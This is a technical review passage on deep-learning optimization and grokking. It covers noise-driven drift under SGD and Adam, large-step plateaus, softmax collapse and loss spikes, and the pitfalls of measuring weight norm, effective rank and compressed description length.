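*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) describes how random noise with an average of zero can move the weights in a definite direction. The noise knocks the weights back and forth across the valley, and the walls push them back toward the floor. Where the valley widens in one direction, those pushes also have a small component in that direction. Nothing opposes this component, so it accumulates. It moves the weights by only about η² per step, where η is the learning rate, so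 a substantial move takes about 1/η² steps. Ignoring constants that depend on the network, that is 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and a million at 0.001.

Blanc and colleagues proved in 2020 that label noise lowers the trace of the Hessian, but their proof covered only about η^−1.6 steps, where η is the learning rate, and the weights barely move in that time. Damian and colleagues extended the result to longer runs. They proved that SGD with label noise gets close to a point where the gradient of the training loss plus a curvature penalty is nearly zero. The penalty is multiplied by ησ²/B, where σ² is the variance of the label noise and B is the batch size. At small learning rates the penalty is a quarter of the trace, and at larger ones it penalizes the directions of highest curvature more than proportionally.

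Li, Wang and Arora then described the whole drift over 1/η² steps, for any pattern of noise. They applied their result to a model with d inputs, of which only κ matter. With label noise, SGD can learn this model from about κ·ln d examples, whatever the starting weights. Gradient descent without noise, started from large weights, needs a number of examples proportional to d. For 10 relevant inputs out of 10,000, again ignoring constants, that means about 92 examples instead of 10,000.

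Flatness and simplicity are different properties, and the link between them has been proved only for certain models. Gatmiry, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization*, studied networks with one hidden layer and output weights fixed at 1. They assumed at least as many input dimensions as training examples, and a smooth activation function such as x³ + x. They proved that in the flattest zero-loss solution, all hidden units respond identically to any given training example, so the feature matrix has rank 1. They also proved that SGD with label noise reaches this solution from any starting point if the learning rate is small enough. In experiments with more examples than dimensions, the units formed a few clusters instead of becoming identical.

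Adam favours a different kind of flatness from SGD. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, proved that with label noise, SGD lowers the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, while Adam lowers the sum of their square roots. Suppose one solution has diagonal entries 9 and 0, and another has 4 and 4. The sums are 9 and 8, so SGD favours the second solution. The sums of square roots are 3 and 4, so Adam favours the first, where only one weight has nonzero curvature.

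In a model where only a few inputs matter and each input has its own pair of weights, this preference helped Adam find the right inputs with less data than SGD needed. When the task was finding a low-rank matrix, Adam did no better than SGD, probably because low rank doesn't mean that few individual weights matter. The paper also notes that Adam can have the opposite effect without noise. An earlier analysis found that, over shorter times and with common settings, full-batch Adam favours sharper regions.

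### Large steps: a plateau above zero loss

The drifts above occur near the bottom of a valley. If the steps are too long, SGD never gets there. Andriushchenko and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has a single weight θ and predicts θ²x. Suppose that every input is 1 and every correct output is 1. The loss is (1 − θ²)²/4, and each step is

θ ← θ + ηθ(1 − θ²)

With η below 1, the weight settles at 1, where the loss is zero. With η = 1.2, it ends up alternating between about 0.73 and 1.14, and the loss alternates between 0.054 and 0.022 indefinitely. They proved that the bouncing persists in this simple model, even when the inputs vary at random.

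One weight leaves nothing to simplify. In a larger network, though, the weights can bounce in a few steep directions while they drift slowly in the others, and the plateau supplies the noise for that drift. Andriushchenko and colleagues showed that a step of SGD is equivalent to a step on the full training set with random errors added to the labels. The average squared size of these errors is proportional to the training loss. A plateau at loss δ therefore acts like constant label noise, even if the real labels are clean. Their model of the slow movement is

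dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(ηδ)·J(θ)ᵀ dB

where J, the Jacobian, holds the derivatives of the predictions, and dB is random noise.

The factor J makes the noise multiplicative. A weight that has little influence on the predictions receives little noise. Multiplicative noise tends to shrink the quantity it acts on. For example, if a number starts at 1 and is repeatedly multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, its average stays at 1. But one increase and one decrease together multiply it by 0.75, so after ten of each it is only about 0.06. In a network, the gradient restores whatever is needed to fit the training examples, and the noise can shrink the rest.

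This effect has been proved mathematically for diagonal linear networks, which multiply each input xᵢ by a product of two weights, uᵢvᵢ. The noise in uᵢ is proportional to vᵢ, and vice versa. If only a few inputs matter, the products for all the others shrink exponentially toward zero, while the useful ones fluctuate near their correct values. Lowering the step size afterwards removes the fluctuations. The theory predicts that the time needed for simplification is inversely proportional to δ, so the network simplifies faster when the loss plateaus at a higher value.

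Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this with 80 examples, each with 200 inputs, of which 20 mattered. With large steps, the training loss levelled off at about 0.03. During that plateau, the number of nonzero products and the rank of the Jacobian both fell, and runs with a longer plateau ended with a lower test loss. Noise and large steps were both necessary. SGD with small steps produced no plateau, and gradient descent on the full dataset generally missed the sparsest solution, even with large steps.

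For other networks, the shrinking of unneeded features is a conjecture with experimental support. In one of the clearer tests, a network with 10 units per hidden layer learned to imitate a random network with 2. Runs that spent longer on the plateau had a lower test loss and fewer distinct, active units. A better fit to the training data can't explain the difference, because all the runs reached the same training loss of 0.001. Even larger steps left a small ReLU network unable to fit all its training points.

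The DenseNet image classifiers described in the first section also ended with sparser activations and lower test error after a longer plateau. The gap was most striking for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, whose test error ranged from 12% to 35% depending on the step size and when it was lowered. But that experiment used weight decay, which larger steps strengthen in standard SGD, so we can't separate their effects. The DenseNets were trained without weight decay, so their results are better evidence that large steps help by themselves.

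This order of events is the reverse of grokking: these networks simplify first and fit the data fully only when the step size falls.

#### Constant-then-decay schedules in language models

Some language-model training runs use a similar schedule, keeping the learning rate constant for a long period and then decaying it over a short one. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* attributes the sudden drop in loss at the end of such a run mostly to shrinking noise, after slower progress along the floor of a valley in the loss landscape.

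That account explains progress on the loss but doesn't imply that the model's features become sparser in the meantime. The image-classifier results are also hard to apply to language models, because they come from networks trained with SGD over many passes through a limited dataset until they fit it. Language models usually train with a variant of Adam on far more text and never reach zero loss. The 2025 theory of Adam doesn't resolve this, because it assumes a constant learning rate and weights already close to a minimum. Finding out whether a language model simplifies during the constant period would require measuring its features at several checkpoints and comparing runs with different learning rates.

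### Grokking without weight decay

None of these forces fully explains why some networks grok without weight decay. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* suggests that this can happen in classification but not in regression. But *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) cites several cases in which networks with one hidden layer grokked without weight decay when trained with squared error. Some of the disagreement may be about terms, because at least one of those cases is modular arithmetic, a classification task. When Prieto and colleagues tried the same settings with more hidden layers, the networks didn't generalize.

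They focus mainly on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. It uses the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. As in Varma and colleagues' theory, a network that gets every training answer right can still lower this loss by enlarging its logits. If there are two possible answers and the correct one's logit is 2 higher, the loss is 0.127. Doubling both logits lowers it to 0.018 without changing the answer. Prieto and colleagues call this naïve loss minimization. In many networks, scaling up all the weights has the same effect. After their networks had fitted the training data, the updates to the output layer aligned closely with the direction that scales up its weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9.

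Eventually the logits become too large for the computer to calculate the loss accurately. In the common 32-bit format, adding a number smaller than about 10⁻⁷ to 1 gives exactly 1. When the correct logit exceeds the others by more than about 16, their exponentials are that small relative to its own, so the computer rounds both the loss and the gradient for the correct answer to zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

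One experiment tested whether collapse prevents grokking by training networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With a small training set, test accuracy never rose. With somewhat larger ones, it began to rise but stopped when collapse set in. Collapse happened later in 64-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit. Manually setting the correct answer's gradient to zero stopped generalization similarly.

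Two changes to the training method then separated the causes:

- **StableMax** replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that grows only linearly, which prevents the collapse. Networks that had only memorized now grokked on three standard tasks, without weight decay.
- **⊥Grad** removes the part of the gradient that points along the current weights, which prevents the scaling itself. Networks then generalized without the usual delay, and one transformer learned modular subtraction to 100% test accuracy within 400 steps.

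With StableMax, the weight norm increased substantially while the networks grokked, so grokking doesn't require a falling weight norm. Measured by weight norm, these networks became more complex as they generalized, though their circuits may have become simpler in some other way. Prieto and colleagues conclude that weight decay helps mainly by counteracting the scaling, which avoids the collapse.

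#### Loss spikes after the collapse

Some runs without weight decay show sudden loss spikes between long flat stretches, a pattern known as the slingshot mechanism. Prieto and colleagues suspected that these spikes help a network escape softmax collapse. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, found that the collapse causes the spikes. When they computed the loss in 64-bit arithmetic and everything else in 32-bit, the spikes disappeared.

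The spikes build up in several steps:

1. Normally, the gradients for all the logits of an example add up to zero. After the collapse, the correct answer's gradient is zero but the others are still slightly positive.
2. This imbalance pushes the average of the output weights in one direction and the average of the last hidden activations in the opposite direction. Each makes the other grow, so both grow exponentially.
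3. Eventually the growth reduces the lead of the correct answer on some examples to below the rounding limit, and its gradient suddenly returns.
4. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, which has become tiny, so it takes a step about 50 times larger than the one before. The loss jumps to the level of random guessing.

Networks can grok without spikes, although in modular division test accuracy rose with each one. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) rewrites the loss calculation to prevent the rounding error, and this eliminated the spikes. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, the corrected version grokked sooner and averaged 100% test accuracy, compared with 94% for the standard version. On the harder task a² + b² modulo 97, without weight decay, a spike near step 1,250 cut the standard version's test accuracy from 61%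 to 23%, while the corrected version continued to 85%. Barron and colleagues attribute the apparent benefit of spikes in other work to the design of those networks. In them, larger weights don't change the output but make later steps relatively smaller, so a spike acts like a cut in the learning rate.

They also found why the logits stop growing under weight decay, a case the two-phase theorem doesn't cover. Adam adds a small constant, ε, to the number it divides by. Once the gradients become smaller than ε, Adam's steps shrink too, and weight decay can balance them. This happens when the correct answer's lead reaches about log(1/ε), or 18.4 for the usual value of 10⁻⁸. The limit for 32-bit arithmetic is 16.6, so a standard run hits the rounding problem shortly before it would have settled. With an ε of 10⁻⁷ or more, the run settles before it reaches that limit.

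#### When the simplification is a numerical side effect

The same problems can make a complexity measure fall. Humayun and colleagues (2024) had earlier reported that networks trained far beyond the point of fitting their data become resistant to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input designed to cause a mistake. At the same time, the networks' local complexity fell, meaning that a ReLU network's function had fewer linear pieces near a data point. They described the change as a form of grokking.

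van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026), in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, reproduced the fall with a four-layer network trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. With squared error and Adam's usual settings, local complexity around the training images began to fall at about the time the loss became unstable. Units then stopped responding to any training image, and accuracy got worse. The cause was Adam's division by tiny gradients, which made the steps too large. With AMSGrad, a version of Adam that limits this effect, local complexity rose smoothly and levelled off, and the number of dead units stayed stable.

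With cross-entropy, local complexity fell and units died in 32-bit arithmetic but not in 64-bit. Test accuracy improved slightly in the 32-bit run, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Much of the apparent resistance to attacks was also false, because the attack relied on gradients that softmax collapse had made useless. A late fall in complexity therefore needs two control runs, one with the loss computed in 64-bit arithmetic and one with AMSGrad or a larger ε.

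## Measuring weight norm and effective rank

Weight norm and effective rank are the easiest measures of simplification to compute, because they require only the weights, not data or knowledge of the learned algorithm. But they are easy to misread, because both can change while the network computes exactly the same function, and researchers disagree about whether a falling norm causes grokking or only accompanies it.

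### What to log

For a single matrix W, the weight norm, or square root of the sum of squared weights, is the Frobenius norm ‖W‖. The norm of the whole network combines the matrices, as in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026):

total norm = √(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² + …)

The separate norms are worth keeping along with the total because they show which layer is changing. Biases should have their own entry because many training setups exempt them from weight decay. Some papers divide the total by the square root of the number of weights to get the root-mean-square (RMS) norm, which measures the typical size of one weight.

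Effective rank measures how many directions a matrix uses. It starts from the singular values, the strengths of the matrix's independent directions. The calculation has three steps:

1. Divide each singular value by their sum, which gives shares pᵢ that add up to 1.
2. Compute the entropy of the shares, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.
3. Raise e to that power.

For singular values of (1, 1, 1, 1), each share is 1/4, the entropy is ln 4, and the effective rank is 4. For (8, 1, 1, 1), the shares are 0.727, 0.091, 0.091 and 0.091. The entropy is 0.232 + 3 × 0.218 = 0.886, and the effective rank is about 2.4.

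Stable rank, a simpler alternative, is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It is more sensitive to one dominant direction. For singular values (8, 1, 1, 1), it is 67/64, or about 1.05. The ordinary rank, which counts singular values above zero, is 4 for both matrices.

| Singular values | Norm | Effective rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.00 | 4.0 | 4.00 |
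| (8, 1, 1, 1) | 8.19 | 2.4 | 1.05 |
| (1, ⅛, ⅛, ⅛) | 1.02 | 2.4 | 1.05 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1.41 | 2.0 | 2.00 |

From the first row to the second, the effective rank falls by 40% because one direction has grown, while the other three are as strong as before. In the third row those three have shrunk to an eighth of their original size, which is much closer to what people mean by simplification. Both ranks are still the same as in the second row, because they depend only on the ratios between singular values. A falling effective rank should therefore be read alongside the singular values, or at least the norm, which rises in one case and falls in the other.

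Weight sparsity is the share of weights that are close to zero, so it depends on a threshold. A fixed threshold can mislead under weight decay. If every weight shrinks tenfold, a weight that started at 0.05 drops below a threshold of 0.01, and the network looks sparser although the weights have kept their proportions. Setting the threshold relative to the RMS weight of each matrix avoids this. *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025) reports that sparsity rose as a network grokked under weight decay, most of all in the later layers. In a run with standard starting weights and no weight decay, sparsity did not change and the network did not grok. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) uses the term sparsity for a different measure, introduced by Merrill and colleagues, which counts hidden units rather than weights. It objects that no theory connects that measure to the learning process.

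#### Which matrices, how often and at what cost

The embedding, the output matrix and both matrices of each feed-forward block are natural choices for these measurements. In an attention head, the query and key matrices affect the attention scores only through their product, so the singular values of the product are more informative than those of either matrix. The same goes for the value and output matrices. In the modular-addition transformer, each key frequency needs one cosine and one sine direction, so an embedding that represented only five frequencies would have an effective rank of at most 10.

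Computing the norm takes about two arithmetic operations per weight. A training step takes roughly six per weight for every example in the batch, so logging the norm at every step causes little slowdown. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* took measurements every 100 steps.

Singular values take more computation than the norm. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, where n is the smaller number, the computation grows as m·n², so doubling both dimensions multiplies it by eight. It is fast for a 128 × 512 matrix but slow for the many large matrices of a language model. Stable rank takes less computation because it needs only the norm and the largest singular value, and repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose finds that value quickly. A reasonable schedule is to log norms at least every 100 steps and compute all singular values at saved checkpoints.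 Since grokking can start after 1,000 steps or 100,000, the checkpoints should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

### When the numbers change but the function does not

Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 8 and dividing its outgoing weights by 8 leaves the network's output unchanged, but it can change the weight norm and effective rank. Suppose a network has four hidden units and both of its weight matrices are the identity, with singular values of (1, 1, 1, 1). Rescaling one unit changes the singular values to (8, 1, 1, 1) in the first matrix and (⅛, 1, 1, 1) in the second. The effective ranks fall from 4 to 2.4 and 3.4, respectively, and the norm of the whole network almost triples, from 2.8 to 8.4.

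Multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant changes the total weight norm but not the effective rank of either layer. Weight decay tends to remove imbalances in scale between layers, since the balanced version of a function has the smaller norm. Norm comparisons between runs with and without weight decay are therefore the most likely to reflect this rescaling instead of a change in the function.

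Scaling every weight at once changes the outputs, but often only their size. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) calls a network homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its outputs by a fixed power of c. ReLU networks without biases have this property. In one with three layers, doubling all the weights multiplies every logit by eight and leaves the predicted answer unchanged. Networks with biases, normalization layers or standard attention generally don't have this property.

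Normalization layers cause a different problem. LayerNorm, the usual kind in transformers, subtracts the mean from a vector of activations and divides the result by its standard deviation, so multiplying its input by ten barely changes its output. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, trained a one-layer transformer with LayerNorm on different amounts of data and recorded its weight norm when it grokked. The total norm had a relative standard deviation of 15–17%. The norm of the output matrix, which comes after the last LayerNorm and sets the size of the logits, varied by only 3–5%. It is therefore worth logging the output matrix's norm separately in a normalized network.

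### Does the norm determine when a network groks?

#### The case for a required norm

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, proposed that networks generalize only within a certain range of norms. They trained networks while rescaling the weights to a fixed norm after every step, repeated this for many norms, and plotted the losses they reached. The training loss formed an L: high at small norms and close to zero above a certain point. The test loss formed a U, with its minimum in a middle range that they call the Goldilocks zone. A network that starts with too large a norm can fit its training data at once, but it generalizes only after weight decay has brought the norm down from w₀ to the zone's value, w_c. If nothing opposes the decay, the number of steps is about

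ln(w₀/w_c) / (ηλ)

where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay.

Liu and colleagues used this account to produce and remove grokking. A small network learning to imitate another one grokked when its starting weights were twice the usual size, with a delay inversely proportional to weight decay. Without weight decay, it never generalized. When its starting weights were half the usual size, it generalized quickly whatever the weight decay. Larger starting weights and a training set of only 1,000 images also produced grokking on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. On an addition task, holding the norm at a small value almost eliminated the delay. A network that predicts a property of molecules grokked without any weight decay, which fits the account less well. Liu and colleagues attribute this to some form of implicit regularization.

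The inverse relation between delay and weight decay is weaker evidence for the norm explanation than it seems. Pracher and colleagues derive the same relation from a different mechanism, in which weight decay leaves a small error on the training examples and that error slowly strengthens the useful features. They also note that linear models with fixed features show the relation. The measured relation can also be shallower than the formula's, which has an exponent of −1 for both λ and η. Across the 297 runs that grokked in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, grokking onset was proportional to λ^−0.64 and η^−0.50.

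*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) provides more direct support, having recorded the weight norm at the moment of grokking in six networks learning addition modulo 97. In the five networks of width 512, the RMS norm at grokking averaged 0.0219, with a standard deviation of 0.0032, even though the networks differed in architecture, activation function and weight decay, and their grokking delays ranged from 12,000 to 180,000 steps. The sixth network, of width 256, grokked at an RMS norm of 0.0695.

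Manir and Rupa conclude that the activation function affects how fast a network reaches the threshold but not the threshold itself. In their comparison, a ReLU network took 6.9 times as long to grok as a network with GELU, a smoother activation function, and both grokked at nearly the same norm. But the GELU network had twice the weight decay, and at equal weight decay the ratio is 3.3.

Other reasons for caution are that each configuration had only one seed and was logged only every 2,000 steps. The norms had also nearly reached a low plateau by the time the networks grokked, and any event on a plateau happens at about the same norm. The similarity also depends on using RMS norm rather than total norm. Judging by the layer sizes, the transformers had about 3.25 million weights and the deeper GELU and ReLU networks about 1.15 million. The total norm at grokking would then be about 46 for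 the transformer with weight decay 1 and about 25 for the GELU network with the lighter weight decay, although their RMS norms differ by only 8%.

#### Networks that grok while the norm rises

*Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks* (Golechha, 2024) tested whether grokking requires a particular low weight norm by repeating the MNIST experiment from *Omnigrok* with an extra loss term, −δ·Σw², that rewards larger weights. With δ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, the network still grokked while its norm kept rising.

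Such a small δ can have an effect because Adam magnifies tiny gradients. Once the gradient of the ordinary loss is negligible, the extra term enlarges each weight by about 4% of the learning rate per step if Adam's ε is at its usual 10⁻⁸. The run's weight decay of 0.01 shrinks each weight by only 1% of the learning rate. Truong and colleagues describe these runs as having no weight decay, but Golechha lists 0.01 among the settings.

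The experiment is a valid counterexample to a fixed threshold, but it covers only one small network, and Golechha found the value of δ by manual search. In a second task, classifying film reviews, the norm fell as usual. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) adds cases without the artificial term, in which networks trained with Adam and no weight decay grokked on modular addition and subtraction while their norms rose continuously. The StableMax runs of Prieto and colleagues showed the same pattern.

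Golechha suggests replacing the norm with other measures, including absolute weight entropy, −Σ|w|·ln|w|. It dropped sharply at grokking whether the norm was rising or falling. However, the formula uses the raw weights instead of shares that add up to 1, so it also responds to their overall size. A weight of 0.4 contributes 0.37, but that contribution falls to 0.18 if the weight grows to 0.8 and to 0.23 if it shrinks to 0.1. The entropy can therefore fall whether the norm rises or falls, even if the relative sizes of the weights stay the same.

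#### Holding the norm fixed

Truong and colleagues intervened on the weight norm. They first trained a small network without normalization on modular addition, with no intervention. With modulus 59, the network reached 90% test accuracy at a norm of 54.8 to 56.4, whether it trained on 30% or 65% of the pairs. The norm at that accuracy was about 49 with weight decay 3 and 63 with weight decay 0.3, and it rose with the modulus.

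They then repeated the runs with the same starting weights and data. Starting at some point after memorization, they rescaled all the weights after each step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of its value when the unconstrained run grokked. The table gives the median number of steps to grokking over 16 seeds, along with results for a one-layer attention model without LayerNorm.

| Norm held at | Small network | Attention model |
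|---|---|---|
| 0.85 × free value | 1,492 | 718 |
| 1.00 × free value | 4,077 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 × free value | 13,426 | 73,966 |

The networks grokked at every norm in the table, so none of these values was required. But the delay grew exponentially with the norm. Each additional 10% roughly doubled the delay for the small network and increased it nearly fivefold for the attention model. At 1.30 times the free value, no run of the small network grokked within 20,000 steps, but most did within 30,000, so someone who stopped at 20,000 could have wrongly concluded that a high norm prevents grokking.

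The repeated rescaling did not itself cause the delay, since rescaling to exactly the free value caused none. A lower effective learning rate does not explain the delay either. Larger weights do lower that rate, because a step of the same length changes their direction less, but an eightfold change in the learning rate altered the delay only by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2, far less than the 19-fold difference between the lowest and highest norms.

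The experiment cannot separate the effect of large weights from that of large logits. The small network has three weight matrices in sequence, so a 15% larger norm can make its logits about 1.5 times larger (1.15³). With LayerNorm, holding any one group of weights above its usual norm delayed grokking by at most a factor of two, which suggests that logit size matters.

The evidence is also stronger for high norms than for low ones. Truong and colleagues found that holding the norm low sped up grokking no more than stronger weight decay did, and they do not count this speedup as a separate effect. On sparse parity, even the delay at high norms matched the delay from weaker weight decay.

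#### Same norm, different speed

In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) compared networks with equal norms but different connections. They trained a network on addition modulo 67 until it generalized, deleted the smallest 60% of its weights, reset the rest to their starting values, and trained it again. The sparse network generalized almost as soon as it fitted the training data.

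Resetting and deleting weights lowers the starting norm, but the lower norm alone did not explain why the sparse network generalized earlier. Full networks with all starting weights scaled down to the same norm generalized much later than the sparse one. Sparsity alone did not explain the difference either, since networks with the same share of weights removed before training by three standard pruning methods did worse than the full network.

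This shows that a good choice of connections can shorten the delay, which is unsurprising because the connections were chosen using a network that had already generalized. It is weaker evidence about the norm, because Minegishi and colleagues matched the norms only at the start. Truong and colleagues found that rescaling the norm once and then letting it recover changed the grokking time by no more than about 15% compared with an untouched run. Only holding the norm throughout training had a large effect. Nobody has yet combined the two designs by comparing sparse and full networks at a norm held equal throughout training.

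#### The norm as a predictor

A measure can be useful for prediction whether or not it is a cause. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* tracked the weight norm in 20 of its runs, 14 of which had a real gap between memorization and grokking. The norm at the memorization step did not predict when a network would grok (rank correlation 0.06, p = 0.83). The rate at which the norm fell did predict this, with faster declines followed by earlier grokking.

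With 14 runs, a correlation of 0.06 is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.6, so the first result is weak evidence of no relation. The second result may partly come from how the rate was calculated. Most of these networks grokked after the norm had fallen to between 0.3 and 0.55 of its value at memorization. If the rate is an average up to grokking onset, a roughly constant total fall guarantees that faster declines go with shorter delays. A useful forecast would need the rate over an early, fixed stretch of the run. Learning rate and weight decay also differed between the runs, and each affects both the rate and the delay.

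#### Can both sides be right?

Experiments that hold the weight norm fixed show that grokking has no threshold norm, which is consistent with networks that grok at high or rising norms. The norm can look like a threshold because it falls along a similar path each time a network trains freely under weight decay, so grokking happens at a similar value. The experiments also show that the norm strongly affects the delay before grokking in networks without normalization.

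No one has yet tested whether that influence extends to the counterexamples. If it does, the networks in Golechha's experiment should have grokked much sooner with their norm held down. Truong and colleagues tested norms only up to 1.3 times the free value, on small arithmetic tasks, so they cannot rule out a ceiling at higher norms. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports a norm-control experiment in which spectral entropy, the logarithm of an effective rank, was closer to the cause of the delay than the norm was.

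### Estimating a dimension from the log

The norm's step-to-step fluctuations may also carry information. Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, proposed a way to estimate from a single logged number in how many independent ways a network is changing during training. One motivation is that a single number takes much less storage than the full weights. For a small image classifier trained for 10,000 steps, the recorded norms took 39 kilobytes and the full sequence of weights took 559 megabytes.

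The method turns the log into a cloud of points. Twenty consecutive values of the norm serve as the coordinates of one point, the next point starts one step later, and a stretch of 1,000 steps gives 981 points. The dimension follows from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If the points lie along a curve, doubling the radius around one of them takes in about twice as many neighbours. On a surface it takes in four times as many. The estimate is

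d = (n(k − 1) − 1) / Σᵢ Σⱼ ln(rᵢₖ / rᵢⱼ)

where n is the number of points, rᵢⱼ is the distance from point i to its j-th nearest neighbour, k is 20, and j runs from 1 to k − 1. Points that share any logged steps do not count as neighbours.

The method works well on signals with a known answer. It gave an estimate of 1.11 for a sum of four tones that repeat together, where one number fixes the state of all four, and 3.92 for four tones with unrelated frequencies. Training is harder because the estimate relies on a system that keeps returning to similar states, and a training run may pass through each state only once. Karlov and Kravatskiy therefore checked it against a direct measure, the participation ratio of the weight updates. This ratio is (Σvᵢ)² / Σvᵢ², where vᵢ are the variances of the updates along their principal directions. It equals 1 when all the variation lies along one line and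 r when r directions share it equally.

They then restricted training partway through, either by freezing layers so that their weights stopped changing or by pruning, which sets a share of the weights to zero and keeps them there. In the small image classifier, the two measures changed as follows:

| Intervention | Dimension from the norm | Participation ratio of updates |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.4% | +40.3% |
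| Freeze all but the last layer | −18.5% | −43.5% |
| Prune 50% of weights | −12.7% | +14.7% |
| Prune 80% of weights | −17.5% | −10.3% |
| Prune 95% of weights | −11.5% | −45.3% |

Freezing lowered both the estimated dimension and the spread of the updates across directions. After 50% pruning, the dimension fell but the updates spread over more directions. Karlov and Kravatskiy give this disagreement as the reason not to interpret a fall in dimension without a second measurement. The disagreement looks smaller next to the first row, since the updates spread out far more in runs without any intervention. The size of the fall is not a reliable guide either, since pruning 95% of the weights lowered the dimension less than pruning 50% did.

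In ResNet-18, a larger classifier, freezing lowered the dimension estimate by about 30%. An alarm rule tuned on the small classifier detected all six freezes without a false alarm, but it missed pruning and cuts in the learning rate. A simpler statistic, the average absolute change in the norm from one step to the next, did better on the small classifier. It detected all 30 interventions made at varying times and raised no alarms in 10 runs without interventions. The dimension estimate detected 19 of the 30 and raised false alarms in five of the 10 runs.

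Even a correct estimate describes how the weights are moving, not how complex the network is. For example, freezing all layers except the last can make the estimate fall sharply, but the frozen layers are no simpler because their weights haven't changed.

The results for grokking are weak. Karlov and Kravatskiy trained transformers on modular addition and on combining permutations, and the estimate peaked while accuracy on held-out examples was rising in only two of six comparable runs. The estimate also dipped around the time of generalization, but the dip depended on the norm's steady drift, which an ordinary plot of the norm already shows. Under 24 of 26 settings of the method, the dip was deeper in every grokking run than in any control run. After they subtracted a straight-line trend from the norm in each stretch of the log, that was true under none of the settings.

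## Measuring how far the weights can be compressed

Weight norm and effective rank each measure only one kind of simplicity. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix has the highest possible effective rank, but it can be described in a few words. Description length is the number of bits needed to store a network that performs within a set tolerance of the original. In principle it accounts for every kind of regularity, but measured values reflect only the kinds that the compression method can exploit.

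### Minimum description length

The minimum description length (MDL) principle treats learning as a problem of sending a message. The sender and receiver both have the inputs, and the sender has to transmit the correct answers in as few bits as possible. The sender can first transmit a model that predicts the answers, followed by whatever information the receiver still needs:

total bits = bits for the model + bits for the answers given the model

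The best model is the one with the smallest total. If the model assigns probability p to the correct answer, encoding that answer takes log₂(1/p) bits, so the second term is the cross-entropy loss summed over the examples.

One example is addition modulo 113 with 2,554 training pairs, a fifth of the total. Without a model, sending each answer takes log₂ 113, or 6.8 bits. The table compares three ways to send all 2,554 answers. The program length is a round number chosen for illustration.

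| Method | Model | Answers given the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 17,400 | 17,400 |
| Lookup table | 17,400 | 0 | 17,400 |
| Program that adds modulo 113 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The lookup table makes every answer certain, but it contains the same 17,400 bits that the sender would otherwise have sent, so it saves no bits.

An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. No algorithm can compute it in general, but a compressed file together with its decompressor is a program that outputs the original, so their combined size is an upper bound.

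### Removing the noise before compressing

Running the raw weights through an ordinary compression program gives an almost useless bound on how far they can be compressed. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) did this with bzip2 in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, and the compressed file size barely changed during training, apart from a slight dip when the networks generalized. The weights start as random numbers, and much of that randomness remains after training. If a network works as well with a weight of 0.137 as with 0.1374926, the last four digits are noise, but storing them takes more space than storing the first three. Because this noise doesn't compress, it takes up most of the file.

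No general procedure can decide which information is random. DeMoss and colleagues therefore use the loss to decide, much as JPEG discards image details that people can't see. Their algorithm looks for the smallest file that keeps the training loss within a tolerance ε of the original:

1. Choose a threshold τ between 0 and 1 and a rounding width Δ.
2. Split each weight matrix into its singular directions and keep the fewest whose shares of the total strength add up to at least τ. With singular values of (8, 1, 1, 1), one direction is enough for τ = 0.7 and two for τ = 0.8. If this form would take more numbers than the original matrix, keep the original.
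3. Round every remaining number to the nearest multiple of Δ.
4. Compute the loss of the resulting network. If it differs from the original loss by ε or more, reject the result.
5. Otherwise, compress the numbers with bzip2 and record the file size.
6. Use the result to choose a more promising τ and Δ, and repeat. The smallest accepted file is the complexity estimate.

The search in the last step uses Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of how the two settings affect the file size. The resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from naive compression.

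### Complexity rises and then falls during grokking

DeMoss and colleagues applied this algorithm to transformers learning addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, with six random seeds and ε = 1. The networks had one layer for addition and multiplication and two for the other tasks. Their complexity rose while they memorized the training examples, then fell as they generalized. Networks trained without regularization also became more complex as they memorized, but they generally stayed complex and never generalized.

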